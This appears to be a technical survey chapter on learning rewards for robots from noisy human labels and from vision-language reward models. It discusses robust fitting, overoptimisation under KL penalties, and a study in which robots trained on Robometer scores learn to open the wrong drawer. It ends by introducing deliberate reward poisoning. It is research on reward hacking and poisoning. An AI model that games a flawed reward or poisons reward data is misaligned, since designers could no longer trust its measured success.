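Random labelling errors shrink the reward gap between two behaviours without reversing it. If people press the wrong button 20% of the time, the smooth pull wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of comparisons, and the fitted gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21. More labels make up for the loss. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning with 300,000 comparisons, including 33.6% whose labels had been altered by random choice. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser.

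A consistent bias is different, because collecting more labels does not correct it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot to finish quickly, even if it might damage property. If 70% of annotators prefer a fast pull that scratches the cabinet, the learned reward for the fast pull will be 0.85 higher than for the alternative, however many people the designers ask.

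Other errors depend on what the clips show. People make more mistakes when two clips are nearly alike, or when an important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) illustrates the second case with a barely visible football. These errors can do less harm than random slips, since confusing two almost equally good pulls does little harm, but they can do more if people miss the one detail that separates a good pull from a bad one.

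### An error term for every label

Bukharin and colleagues developed a method called R3M that limits how much any surprising label can count. It gives each comparison i its own error term δᵢ:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{other}) = \sigma(g_i + \delta_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here gᵢ is the score of the chosen clip minus the score of the other. With δᵢ = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A positive δᵢ accounts for a choice that the scores make unlikely. Without some restriction, the program could account for every label in this way and learn nothing about the reward, so R3M charges for the error terms:

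$$-\ln \sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

This charge on the absolute size is an *l1 penalty*. It keeps an error term at exactly zero unless raising it reduces the loss by more than it costs. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the reward model fixed and calculate the best error term for each comparison in the batch, which is δᵢ = max{ln(1/λ − 1) − gᵢ, 0}.
2. Keep the error terms fixed and adjust the reward model slightly to reduce the loss.

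With λ = 0.3, the logarithm in the first step is 0.85. A vote for the smooth pull has g = 2.94, so its error term is zero. A vote for the jerky pull has g = −2.94 and gets an error term of 3.79, which raises its probability from 5% to 70%. This lowers the vote's weight in the fit from 0.95 to 0.3, which is λ, the maximum weight for any label. Refitting the original 19-to-1 result raises the gap from 2.94 to 4.13. The new gap is an improvement if the one vote for the jerky pull was a mistake, but it is too large if one person in 20 really does prefer that pull.

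The formula needs no search, so the error terms add almost nothing to the computing time.

### What R3M achieved on simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, with labels computed from the true reward and then corrupted in one of three ways. *Stochastic* errors fall mostly on close comparisons. *Myopic* errors come from judging a clip mainly by its last moments. *Irrational* errors reverse the clearest comparisons. In batches of 64, the three irrational settings flip 4, 8 or 16 labels, or 6.25%, 12.5% and 25%. The table gives returns as a share of what the robot earned when it trained on the true reward, averaged over 10 runs:

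| Label errors | Half-cheetah, ordinary fit | Half-cheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary fit | Ant, R3M | Hopper, ordinary fit | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, weakest | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Stochastic, strongest | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Myopic, strongest | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Irrational, 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
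| Irrational, 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Irrational, 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot and error setting, but many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. For the hopper at 6.25%, for example, the standard deviation of R3M's result was 0.43. When a quarter of the labels were wrong on the clearest comparisons, both methods failed. R3M also had an advantage in tuning, because Bukharin and colleagues tried nine values of λ and chose settings by the return of the resulting policy. Designers who know only the labels couldn't choose settings this way.

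The theory behind R3M assumes that wrong labels are *sparse*. If s of the n labels have an error term, each of limited size, the squared error of the learned reward is at most a constant times

$$\frac{4s + C_0\,|S||A|}{n}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and C₀ is another constant. The theorem covers attempts of a single step. If s grows more slowly than n, the error shrinks to zero as labels accumulate. But if people are wrong 10% of the time, s/n stays at 0.1 and the limit stops shrinking.

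The theorem doesn't show that the error terms help, either. It sets the penalty to 1/n on a loss averaged over n labels, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formulas above. At that setting, raising an error term always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, so all the error terms stay at zero and R3M becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. The case for the error terms therefore depends on the experiments, which used λ from 0.1 to 0.9.

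### Removing suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) discards suspect labels instead of limiting their influence. It calculates −ln P for each label, where P is again the probability that the current reward model gives to the choice. If the model's loss on each correct label is at most 0.1, it gives that label a probability of at least 90%, so a flipped label gets at most about 10% and its −ln P is at least 2.35. RIME drops labels whose −ln P exceeds a threshold calculated this way plus a margin, which is wider early in training. But if P is below 1 in 1,000, it reverses the label and keeps it.

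A new reward model can't identify wrong labels because its predictions are close to random. RIME therefore starts by training the model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With 30% of labels flipped, a simulated walker scored 457 with the label filters alone, 483 with this warm start alone and 741 with both.

The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, at the same 30% error rate. The first two rows show returns and the others show success rates:

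| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 431 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 4,000 | 125 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 22% | 80% |
| Hammering a nail | 80,000 | 9% | 59% |

These gains require many labels. With half as many, RIME's success rate on the button task was 39%. If a person took five seconds per comparison, the hammer task would need 111 hours of labelling. The R3M experiments used different simulators, so these results can't show which method is better.

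Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME on labels from five students with no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a simulated hopper that was supposed to do backflips, and nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts. With RIME, the hopper still learned consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels. An error rate of 40% is far from sparse, whereas R3M flagged only 1.2% of the labels in a dataset of chatbot conversations and 10.8% in one of text summaries.

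*TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select trustworthy labels for one another, and adds a few expert demonstrations. Its labels came from a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, and up to 40% of the labels were wrong. Its success rate on a simulated drawer-opening task improved by more than 40%.

Li and colleagues then tested RIME on errors that depend on the clips. With 40% of labels wrong at random, a simulated half-cheetah had a return of 309. When the same share of errors fell on pairs that looked alike and that the reward model could not tell apart, the return was 0.04. On the walker at 40%, however, errors on similar clips did less harm, with a return of 360 compared with 120 for random errors. RIME often lost its advantage over methods with no filter. On the half-cheetah, it was not the best method in 94% of the settings.

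This is because the right label and the wrong one both have a −ln P of 0.69 when the reward model predicts 50% for a pair, so no threshold can separate them. R3M has the same problem, since it would give both labels the same error term.

Such methods can make the learned reward worse when annotators share a bias. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the pull that scratches the cabinet, the 30 who disagree look like outliers. The ordinary fit gives the scratching pull a reward lead of 0.85, and R3M with λ = 0.3 raises it to 1.91.

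### Why an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy

Even perfect labels don't guarantee a good policy. A reward model can be accurate on nearly all the clips people labelled and still overrate a few rare ones, and reinforcement learning will push the policy toward the behaviour in those clips.

Suppose designers collect clips from a *reference policy* that behaves in three ways. Rewards run from 0 to 1:

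| Behaviour | Share of clips | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fails to open it | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Tips the cabinet so the drawer slides out | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001, because it is wrong about one clip in 1,000. But a policy that maximises the model's score always tips the cabinet, so it gets a true reward of 0 when 0.8 was possible. If tipping were a thousand times rarer in the clips, the mean squared error would be one in a million, but the regret would still be 0.8.

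Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit that contains both parts of the problem. Their setting is language models, but the argument works for robots as well:

$$|\text{observed value} - \text{true value}| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the training data}}$$

χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the training data, much as it did in the work of Laidlaw and colleagues. The limit holds only if χ² is finite, so the training data must include everything the policy does. For the policy that always tips the cabinet, 1 + χ² is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The limit is therefore √1,000 × 0.0316 = 1, which equals the size of the error.

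Regret depends on how wrong the model is about two policies, the truly best one and the one that maximises the model's score. Applying the limit to both gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\text{best}}} + \sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\text{learned}}}\Big)\sqrt{\text{mean squared error}}$$

If every behaviour makes up at least 0.1% of the data, neither square root in the brackets exceeds 31.6. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the mean squared error would have to be under 0.0000025, or 400 times smaller than it is here. Designers can't check the error directly, because comparisons don't reveal the true reward.

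Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a related result for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The Bradley-Terry fit converges under a measure of error that depends on which comparisons people made, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which assumes lower rewards where data are thin, performs well if the data cover good behaviour.

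### What a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can do

The usual precaution is to charge the policy for departing from the reference policy. The charge is β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a single choice, the best policy under this rule is

$$\pi(\text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{behaviour})\; e^{\,\text{score}/\beta}$$

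Applied to the three behaviours above, it gives:

| Penalty β | Share that tips the cabinet | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

In a wide range of simulated environments, Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that as the penalty weakens, the observed reward keeps rising while the true reward rises and then collapses. The paper proposed a rule for stopping training before the decline, with a limit on the regret.

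The right penalty depends on errors that the designers haven't seen. If the reference policy tipped the cabinet in 2% of attempts instead of 0.1%, and opened the drawer in 88%, a β of 0.1 would reduce the true reward from 0.70 to 0.68. A penalty strong enough to be safe in every case would leave the robot with the reference policy.

Another option is to update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it periodically, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the policy's current behaviour. This improved results on text summaries and chatbot answers. The method can't help with behaviour that nobody labelled, and it makes rare labels very influential. If only ten of 10,000 clips show a robot tipping a cabinet, the reward for a policy that mostly tips cabinets would depend largely on those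 ten labels, and a few labelling errors could determine whether tipping is rewarded.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) focuses on choosing which examples to label. It proves an upper bound on regret that depends on the reward error on the labelled examples and on how well those examples cover the range between the current policy and the ideal one. It then derives a sampling method that keeps this bound low.

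### Labelling behaviour before it happens

An early answer to the coverage problem was ReQueST, the method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* in which a person labels generated behaviour before deployment. The program first learns from recorded data how actions change the state. It then constructs imaginary behaviour that maximises

$$J(\text{behaviour}) + \lambda \log p(\text{behaviour})$$

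where p is the probability of the behaviour under the learned simulation and λ, unrelated to R3M's penalty, controls how realistic the result must be. J takes four forms, each of which produces a different kind of example:

- behaviour that the reward model scores highly, to expose false positives
- behaviour that it scores poorly, to collect examples of danger
- behaviour on which several copies of the model disagree
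- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far

A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the program retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. In the cabinet example, tipping has the highest score, so the program would show it to a person straight away, provided the simulation included cabinets that tip.

In the clearest experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap, but in the upper right during the final test, close to the trap. The reward model wrongly extrapolated from its early labels that moving up and to the right past the goal was good, so the first high-scoring examples were in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error. The final model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap,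 whereas agents trained on labels for real behaviour entered it 75% of the time.

The researchers designed this map to favour imaginary examples, and gave the program the rules of movement instead of having it learn them. When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. Removing only the high-scoring examples didn't hurt performance on the map, but removing the examples on which the models disagreed did.

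All the users were simulated, and their labels came from the true reward. Real people would have to judge imaginary clips. In a car-racing game, the program's unrestricted examples were incomprehensible until the researchers forced them to follow the learned simulation.

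## Camera-based reward models that robots learn to exploit

A robot may need thousands of attempts to learn a task, too many for people to watch, so engineers train neural networks to score camera images instead. These networks make mistakes, like any other reward model. The robot also controls much of what the camera records, so it can learn to produce images that the network scores too highly.

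### From success classifiers to general reward models

The simplest camera-based reward model is a *success classifier*. An engineer collects images of finished and unfinished tasks, trains a network to tell them apart, and rewards the robot with the network's estimated probability of success. The classifier may be nearly perfect on images like those the engineer collected, but a learning robot soon produces different ones. Suppose the gripper stops in front of the closed middle drawer, where its dark fingers look like the gap above an open drawer, and the classifier outputs 0.9. The next update makes that pose more likely, and after a few hundred attempts the robot may do little else.

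An early remedy was to keep retraining the classifier on the robot's own images. In 2018, Fu, Singh and colleagues proposed a method called VICE, short for variational inverse control with events. The engineer supplies only images of success. Every image the robot produces counts as a failure, even if the robot really succeeded, and the program retrains the classifier on both sets as the robot learns. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier outputs

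$$D(\text{image}) = \frac{p_{\text{examples}}}{p_{\text{examples}} + p_{\text{robot}}}$$

where the two quantities are how common the image is among the examples and among the robot's images. The deceptive gripper pose never occurs in the examples, so its score falls toward 0. A real success scores close to 1 while the robot rarely achieves it, and 0.5 once it is as common among the robot's images as among the examples. Success therefore still earns more than the gripper pose. The remedy works less well when a failure closely resembles a success, because the network may not be able to separate them.

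In a 2019 extension, the robot occasionally showed a person the images that its classifier rated most highly, and the person labelled them as successes or failures. False positives among these images do the most damage, so a few labels could correct the worst errors.

Both methods need a new classifier for every task, whereas a single vision-language model can score many tasks. The engineer types "open the middle drawer", and the model scores a video of the attempt. The score often measures progress instead of only success or failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, compared these two kinds of score in simulation. Robots learned nearly as fast from a model's progress scores as from the simulator's true reward, and much more slowly from a model's success-or-failure scores. Progress scores on a five-level scale worked about as well as continuous ones.

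To train such a model, engineers need examples of failure, but most public robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by giving some successful videos a new instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut some videos short while keeping the original instruction. Without these artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

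In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million videos, including many real failures. In a successful video with T frames, frame t has a target progress of t/T. A failed attempt has no obvious progress value at each moment, so the model instead learns to rank a success above a failure at the same task, a normal video above one that runs partly backwards, and a video that matches the instruction above a video of some other task. The finished model, Robometer, takes eight frames and an instruction and outputs the progress and probability of success at each frame.

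### How often the models are wrong

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos with scores that people had checked. Their own larger model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Accuracy also varied widely between robots. On videos of a two-armed robot handling towels, RoboReward-8B was off by 1.39 points on average.

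A model's average error doesn't show whether it scores attempts too high or too low. A model that gives 4 points to a perfect attempt and one that gives 2 points to a complete failure are both off by one point, but only the second rewards a failure.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm with several sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
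|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The more accurate model gave better results, which fits a simulated test in which reward accuracy correlated with the final success rate at 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a fixed set of videos is a useful guide to how well a robot will learn.

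False positives were a serious problem for the smaller RoboReward model in a test by Liang and colleagues. A real robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table, and the reward model decided when the robot had succeeded and the attempt should end. Of RoboReward's 51 reports of success, 45 were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer, another reward model, reported 18 successes, all of them real. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then add the lid. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the corn landed beside the pot, and the success rate stayed at 20%, while it reached 70% with Robometer.

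On 100 videos of seven other tasks, Robometer detected an average of 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 30% of successes. It also gets no force data, so it can't detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

### A stricter threshold

An obvious precaution is to require more certainty before accepting a success. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, included an adjustable threshold in a system that lets a robot practise inside a learned video simulation. A vision-language model judges each simulated attempt and accepts it if

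$$P(\text{"yes, the task is complete"}) > \alpha$$

The policy then learns to imitate the accepted attempts, including any failures the judge accepted by mistake. Raising α makes the judge more conservative. The unmodified model wasn't accurate enough, so the researchers first retrained it on real attempts with known outcomes. The whole system raised the success rate by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which came from the simulated attempts.

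A stricter threshold helps only if failures score lower than successes. Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score 20,992 attempts by policies learning to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. About a third succeeded, and about a sixth opened the upper drawer instead. But of the 256 highest-scoring attempts, 156 opened the upper drawer, and so did 13 of the top 16. On this task, a very strict threshold would have selected mainly failures.

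### Learning to open the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied what a robot learns from scores like these. In their simulated task, an attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot opens that drawer more than 20 mm further.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of movements by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. The policy had first learned from demonstrations. The researchers then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with a reward at the end of each attempt. In five training runs, the reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success. In five others, it was the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open. They later tried two other rewards, with three runs each,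 and tested all the policies on the same 512 starting conditions.

The policy initially succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
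| Robometer with a cost for every step | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss the second change and conclude that the training was working. The wrong-drawer share rose in each of the five runs, by between 9.2 and 13.5 points, and again in three repeat runs on a second machine.

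The last row follows Liang and colleagues' published recipe for training robots with Robometer. The robot receives a penalty for each step, and the attempt counts as finished when the probability of success exceeds 0.6. On this task, opening the wrong drawer usually reached that threshold sooner than opening the right one, so it also incurred fewer penalties.

To find out where the extra failures came from, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. They used a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards, and a different cabinet layout. Over five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had previously achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training with Robometer mostly turned unproductive attempts into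 drawer openings, both correct and incorrect.

The same pattern appeared on a physical Franka arm. The researchers built a matching cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the completion signal. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal.

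Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task in the instruction but hardly on which drawer it names. The researchers scored the same videos again with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer opening still averaged 0.75, while videos of the top drawer opening averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also gave the middle-drawer videos higher scores, though only slightly.

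Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to reject videos of other tasks. But another task chosen at random usually involves a different action or scene, so a model can learn to reject it without learning to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### Why both kinds of drawer opening increase

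Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. Despite this difference, training does not favour successes at the expense of opening the wrong drawer. The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate the actual effect of training.

Suppose an attempt can end in several ways. Outcome i has an initial share qᵢ and a score rᵢ, and training chooses new shares pᵢ to maximise

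$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

At the best mix, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing. This means that rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) has the same value for every outcome, and therefore

$$p_i = \frac{q_i\,e^{k r_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{k r_j}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

This rule also gave the shares for the robot that tips the cabinet. A higher k means a weaker penalty and so stronger training.

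The drawer policy starts with 17.2% successes, 14.1% wrong-object failures and 68.7% other failures, which have an average score of about 0.18. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every attempt in a class gets the average score for that class. At a strength of 1, the weights are

$$17.2\,e^{0.64} = 32.6, \qquad 14.1\,e^{0.61} = 26.0, \qquad 68.7\,e^{0.18} = 82.2$$

Dividing by their sum, 140.8, gives shares of about 23%, 18% and 58%. Stronger training continues the trend at first:

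| Strength k | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 18.4% | 58.4% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 27.2% | 36.5% |
| 9 | 59.2% | 37.0% | 3.8% |

A general rule follows from the formula. As k increases, the relative growth rate of each outcome is

$$\frac{d \ln p_i}{dk} = r_i - \bar r$$

where r̄ is the current average score over all attempts. The initial average is only 0.32 because most attempts achieve little. Opening the wrong drawer scores 0.29 above that, so it becomes more common, although it scores slightly less than success. In this simplified calculation, its share stops growing only when the average reaches 0.61, at a strength of about 9. By then, there are hardly any low-scoring attempts left to replace.

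Real scores vary within each class, so Luo and colleagues applied the formula to each of the 512 initial attempts, choosing k to match the increase in reward from training. The formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula underestimated wrong-object failures, possibly because reweighting only changes how often the robot does things it already did, while training also creates new behaviour. PPO also doesn't solve the KL problem exactly.

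The researchers also tested the formula in a simpler setup, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise for the diffusion policy. They used two tasks, two reward models and two learning algorithms. Predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 of the 29 settings. These failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29. None of the six runs that used LIV, an older reward model, on the drawer task showed a clear increase.

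Strong training can instead lower the success rate. When k is large, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores, and on some drawer layouts most of those scores come from wrong-object failures. In one run of the simpler setup, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would notice this drop, but the earlier results are harder to detect because the success rate improves.

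### How good overall accuracy hides the fault

Before using a reward model, engineers often test whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the initial drawer policy's attempts, but only 0.539, barely above chance, when the comparison included only successes and wrong-object failures.

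The overall figure is a weighted average of two comparisons. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 achieved little. Robometer's AUROC for successes against the second group was 0.914, so

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 = 0.850$$

Wrong-object failures, such as choosing the wrong drawer, carry only 17% of the weight in the overall AUROC, so Robometer could have scored every one of them above every success and still reached 0.76. The reward model looks accurate because of unproductive failures, which training replaces with wrong-object failures.

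These results are consistent with the link that Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and success. Their study compared models of very different quality and measured how often the robot completed its task. Better overall accuracy can raise that rate without making one particular failure less common. Even the 0.539 poorly predicts what training will do. Across the five drawer runs with Robometer in the simpler setup, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the growth in those failures. The gap between the failures' score and the average had a correlation of 0.80 with that growth. Five runs are too few to rely on either figure, but the formula gives a reason to expect this result.

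### A check before training

The growth rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before any training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on a set of test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

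The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can come from a simulator or from a person watching the videos.

The difficult part is deciding which attempts to compare a failure with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average over all of them. In the researchers' second task, a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube nearby. The initial policy chose mainly by position. When the researchers swapped a red cube and a nearly identical one, the robot usually went to the same place and picked up the other cube. Training that makes the robot favour one position therefore increases stacks of whichever cube is there and reduces stacks of the other, so the right comparison is between the scores of the two kinds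 of stack.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position. When the near-red cube was in that position, the check predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes changed places, the check predicted no increase, and the rate fell from 18% to zero. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have given a false alarm in the second case, because wrong stacks scored 0.52, above the overall average of 0.34.

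The researchers applied the check in nine studies. In the table, the comparison score is the average of all attempts for the drawer task and of successful stacks for the stacking task:

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | yes | 14% → 26% |
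| Drawer, Robometer with step costs | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red cube in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red cube in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red or blue cube in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | no | 18% → 0% |
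| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when compared with results from policies trained on the simulator's true signal. In the five studies where the researchers predicted an increase, the learned reward produced 5 to 69 points more wrong-object failures than the true signal. There was no difference in the other four. The researchers made seven predictions before training and the two for the first and fourth rows afterwards. The check would also have given a warning on the physical robot. In videos of the initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

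### Repairing the reward

If a reward model fails the check, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. With the second drawer policy, success and wrong-object failures both rose at every stage the researchers measured, so stopping early would have reduced both. They also tried subtracting the score a video received with the instruction "open the top drawer", but this made matters worse because that instruction raised the scores of middle-drawer videos.

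One repair that worked was a small success classifier, similar to VICE. The researchers trained it on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including attempts by policies trained on learned rewards. Unlike VICE, they used the true outcome of each attempt as its label. Training the second drawer policy on this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score did not measurably improve the result.

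Their other repair, *re-rendering*, needs no labels. Robometer rewards the robot for moving the upper drawer, so the program removes that movement from the video. After each attempt, it uses the simulator's record of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, keeps the robot and the middle drawer as recorded, and redraws the images. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot opened the upper drawer, they show its arm in front of a cabinet whose upper drawer hasn't moved.

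This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures among the initial policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs with the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training with the simulator's completion signal. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. In the stacking task, where training with ordinary Robometer had led the robot to stack the wrong cube, the robot stopped doing so and success rose from 19% to 82%.

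To confirm that resetting the objects was responsible, the researchers redrew the images without moving anything back, and wrong-object failures increased as they had before. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had nudged another drawer that far. Training with the rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

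Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore the position of every object. A robot that learns in a real kitchen can't use this method, although a policy trained in simulation can run on a real robot afterwards, as the drawer policies did. The method also hides side effects. A robot that opened both drawers, or knocked over a cup that the instruction didn't mention, would get the same score as one that opened only the middle drawer.

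The evidence for the check and the repair comes from two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. The physical tests cover only the drawer task, with three trained policies per reward. In both tasks, the researchers knew which mistake to look for because they had added a second drawer or cube as a decoy. An engineer with a more cluttered scene would first have to think of the likely mistakes.

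The check also can't measure the score of a failure that the initial policy never produces. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of not appearing in a test of 512 attempts. Training can still make it common, as in the tipped cabinet example.

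## Deliberate corruption of reward data

Researchers classify reward poisoning by what an intruder can change, how much they can change in total, and when. Some intruders can change only the rewards that the robot receives. Others can also change the results of the robot's actions, for example by holding the drawer shut. During live training, an intruder can watch the robot and react to it. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between intruders who must act before they see the robot's choice and more dangerous ones who can act afterwards. If the robot learns from a stored dataset, the intruder alters the data before training and can't react to the robot as it learns.

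The *corruption budget*, C, is the total amount the intruder can change, and its unit varies from paper to paper. If an intruder lowers the reward by 0.1 in each of 200 attempts, C is 20 when it measures the total change in reward and 200 when it counts corrupted attempts. In work on stored data, C is the number of altered records, and in work on preference labels, it is the number of flipped labels.

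### The price of misleading a learner

Suppose the robot can pull the drawer with either of two grips, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, and an intruder wants it to settle on the worse grip. Researchers call this kind of repeated choice a *bandit problem*.

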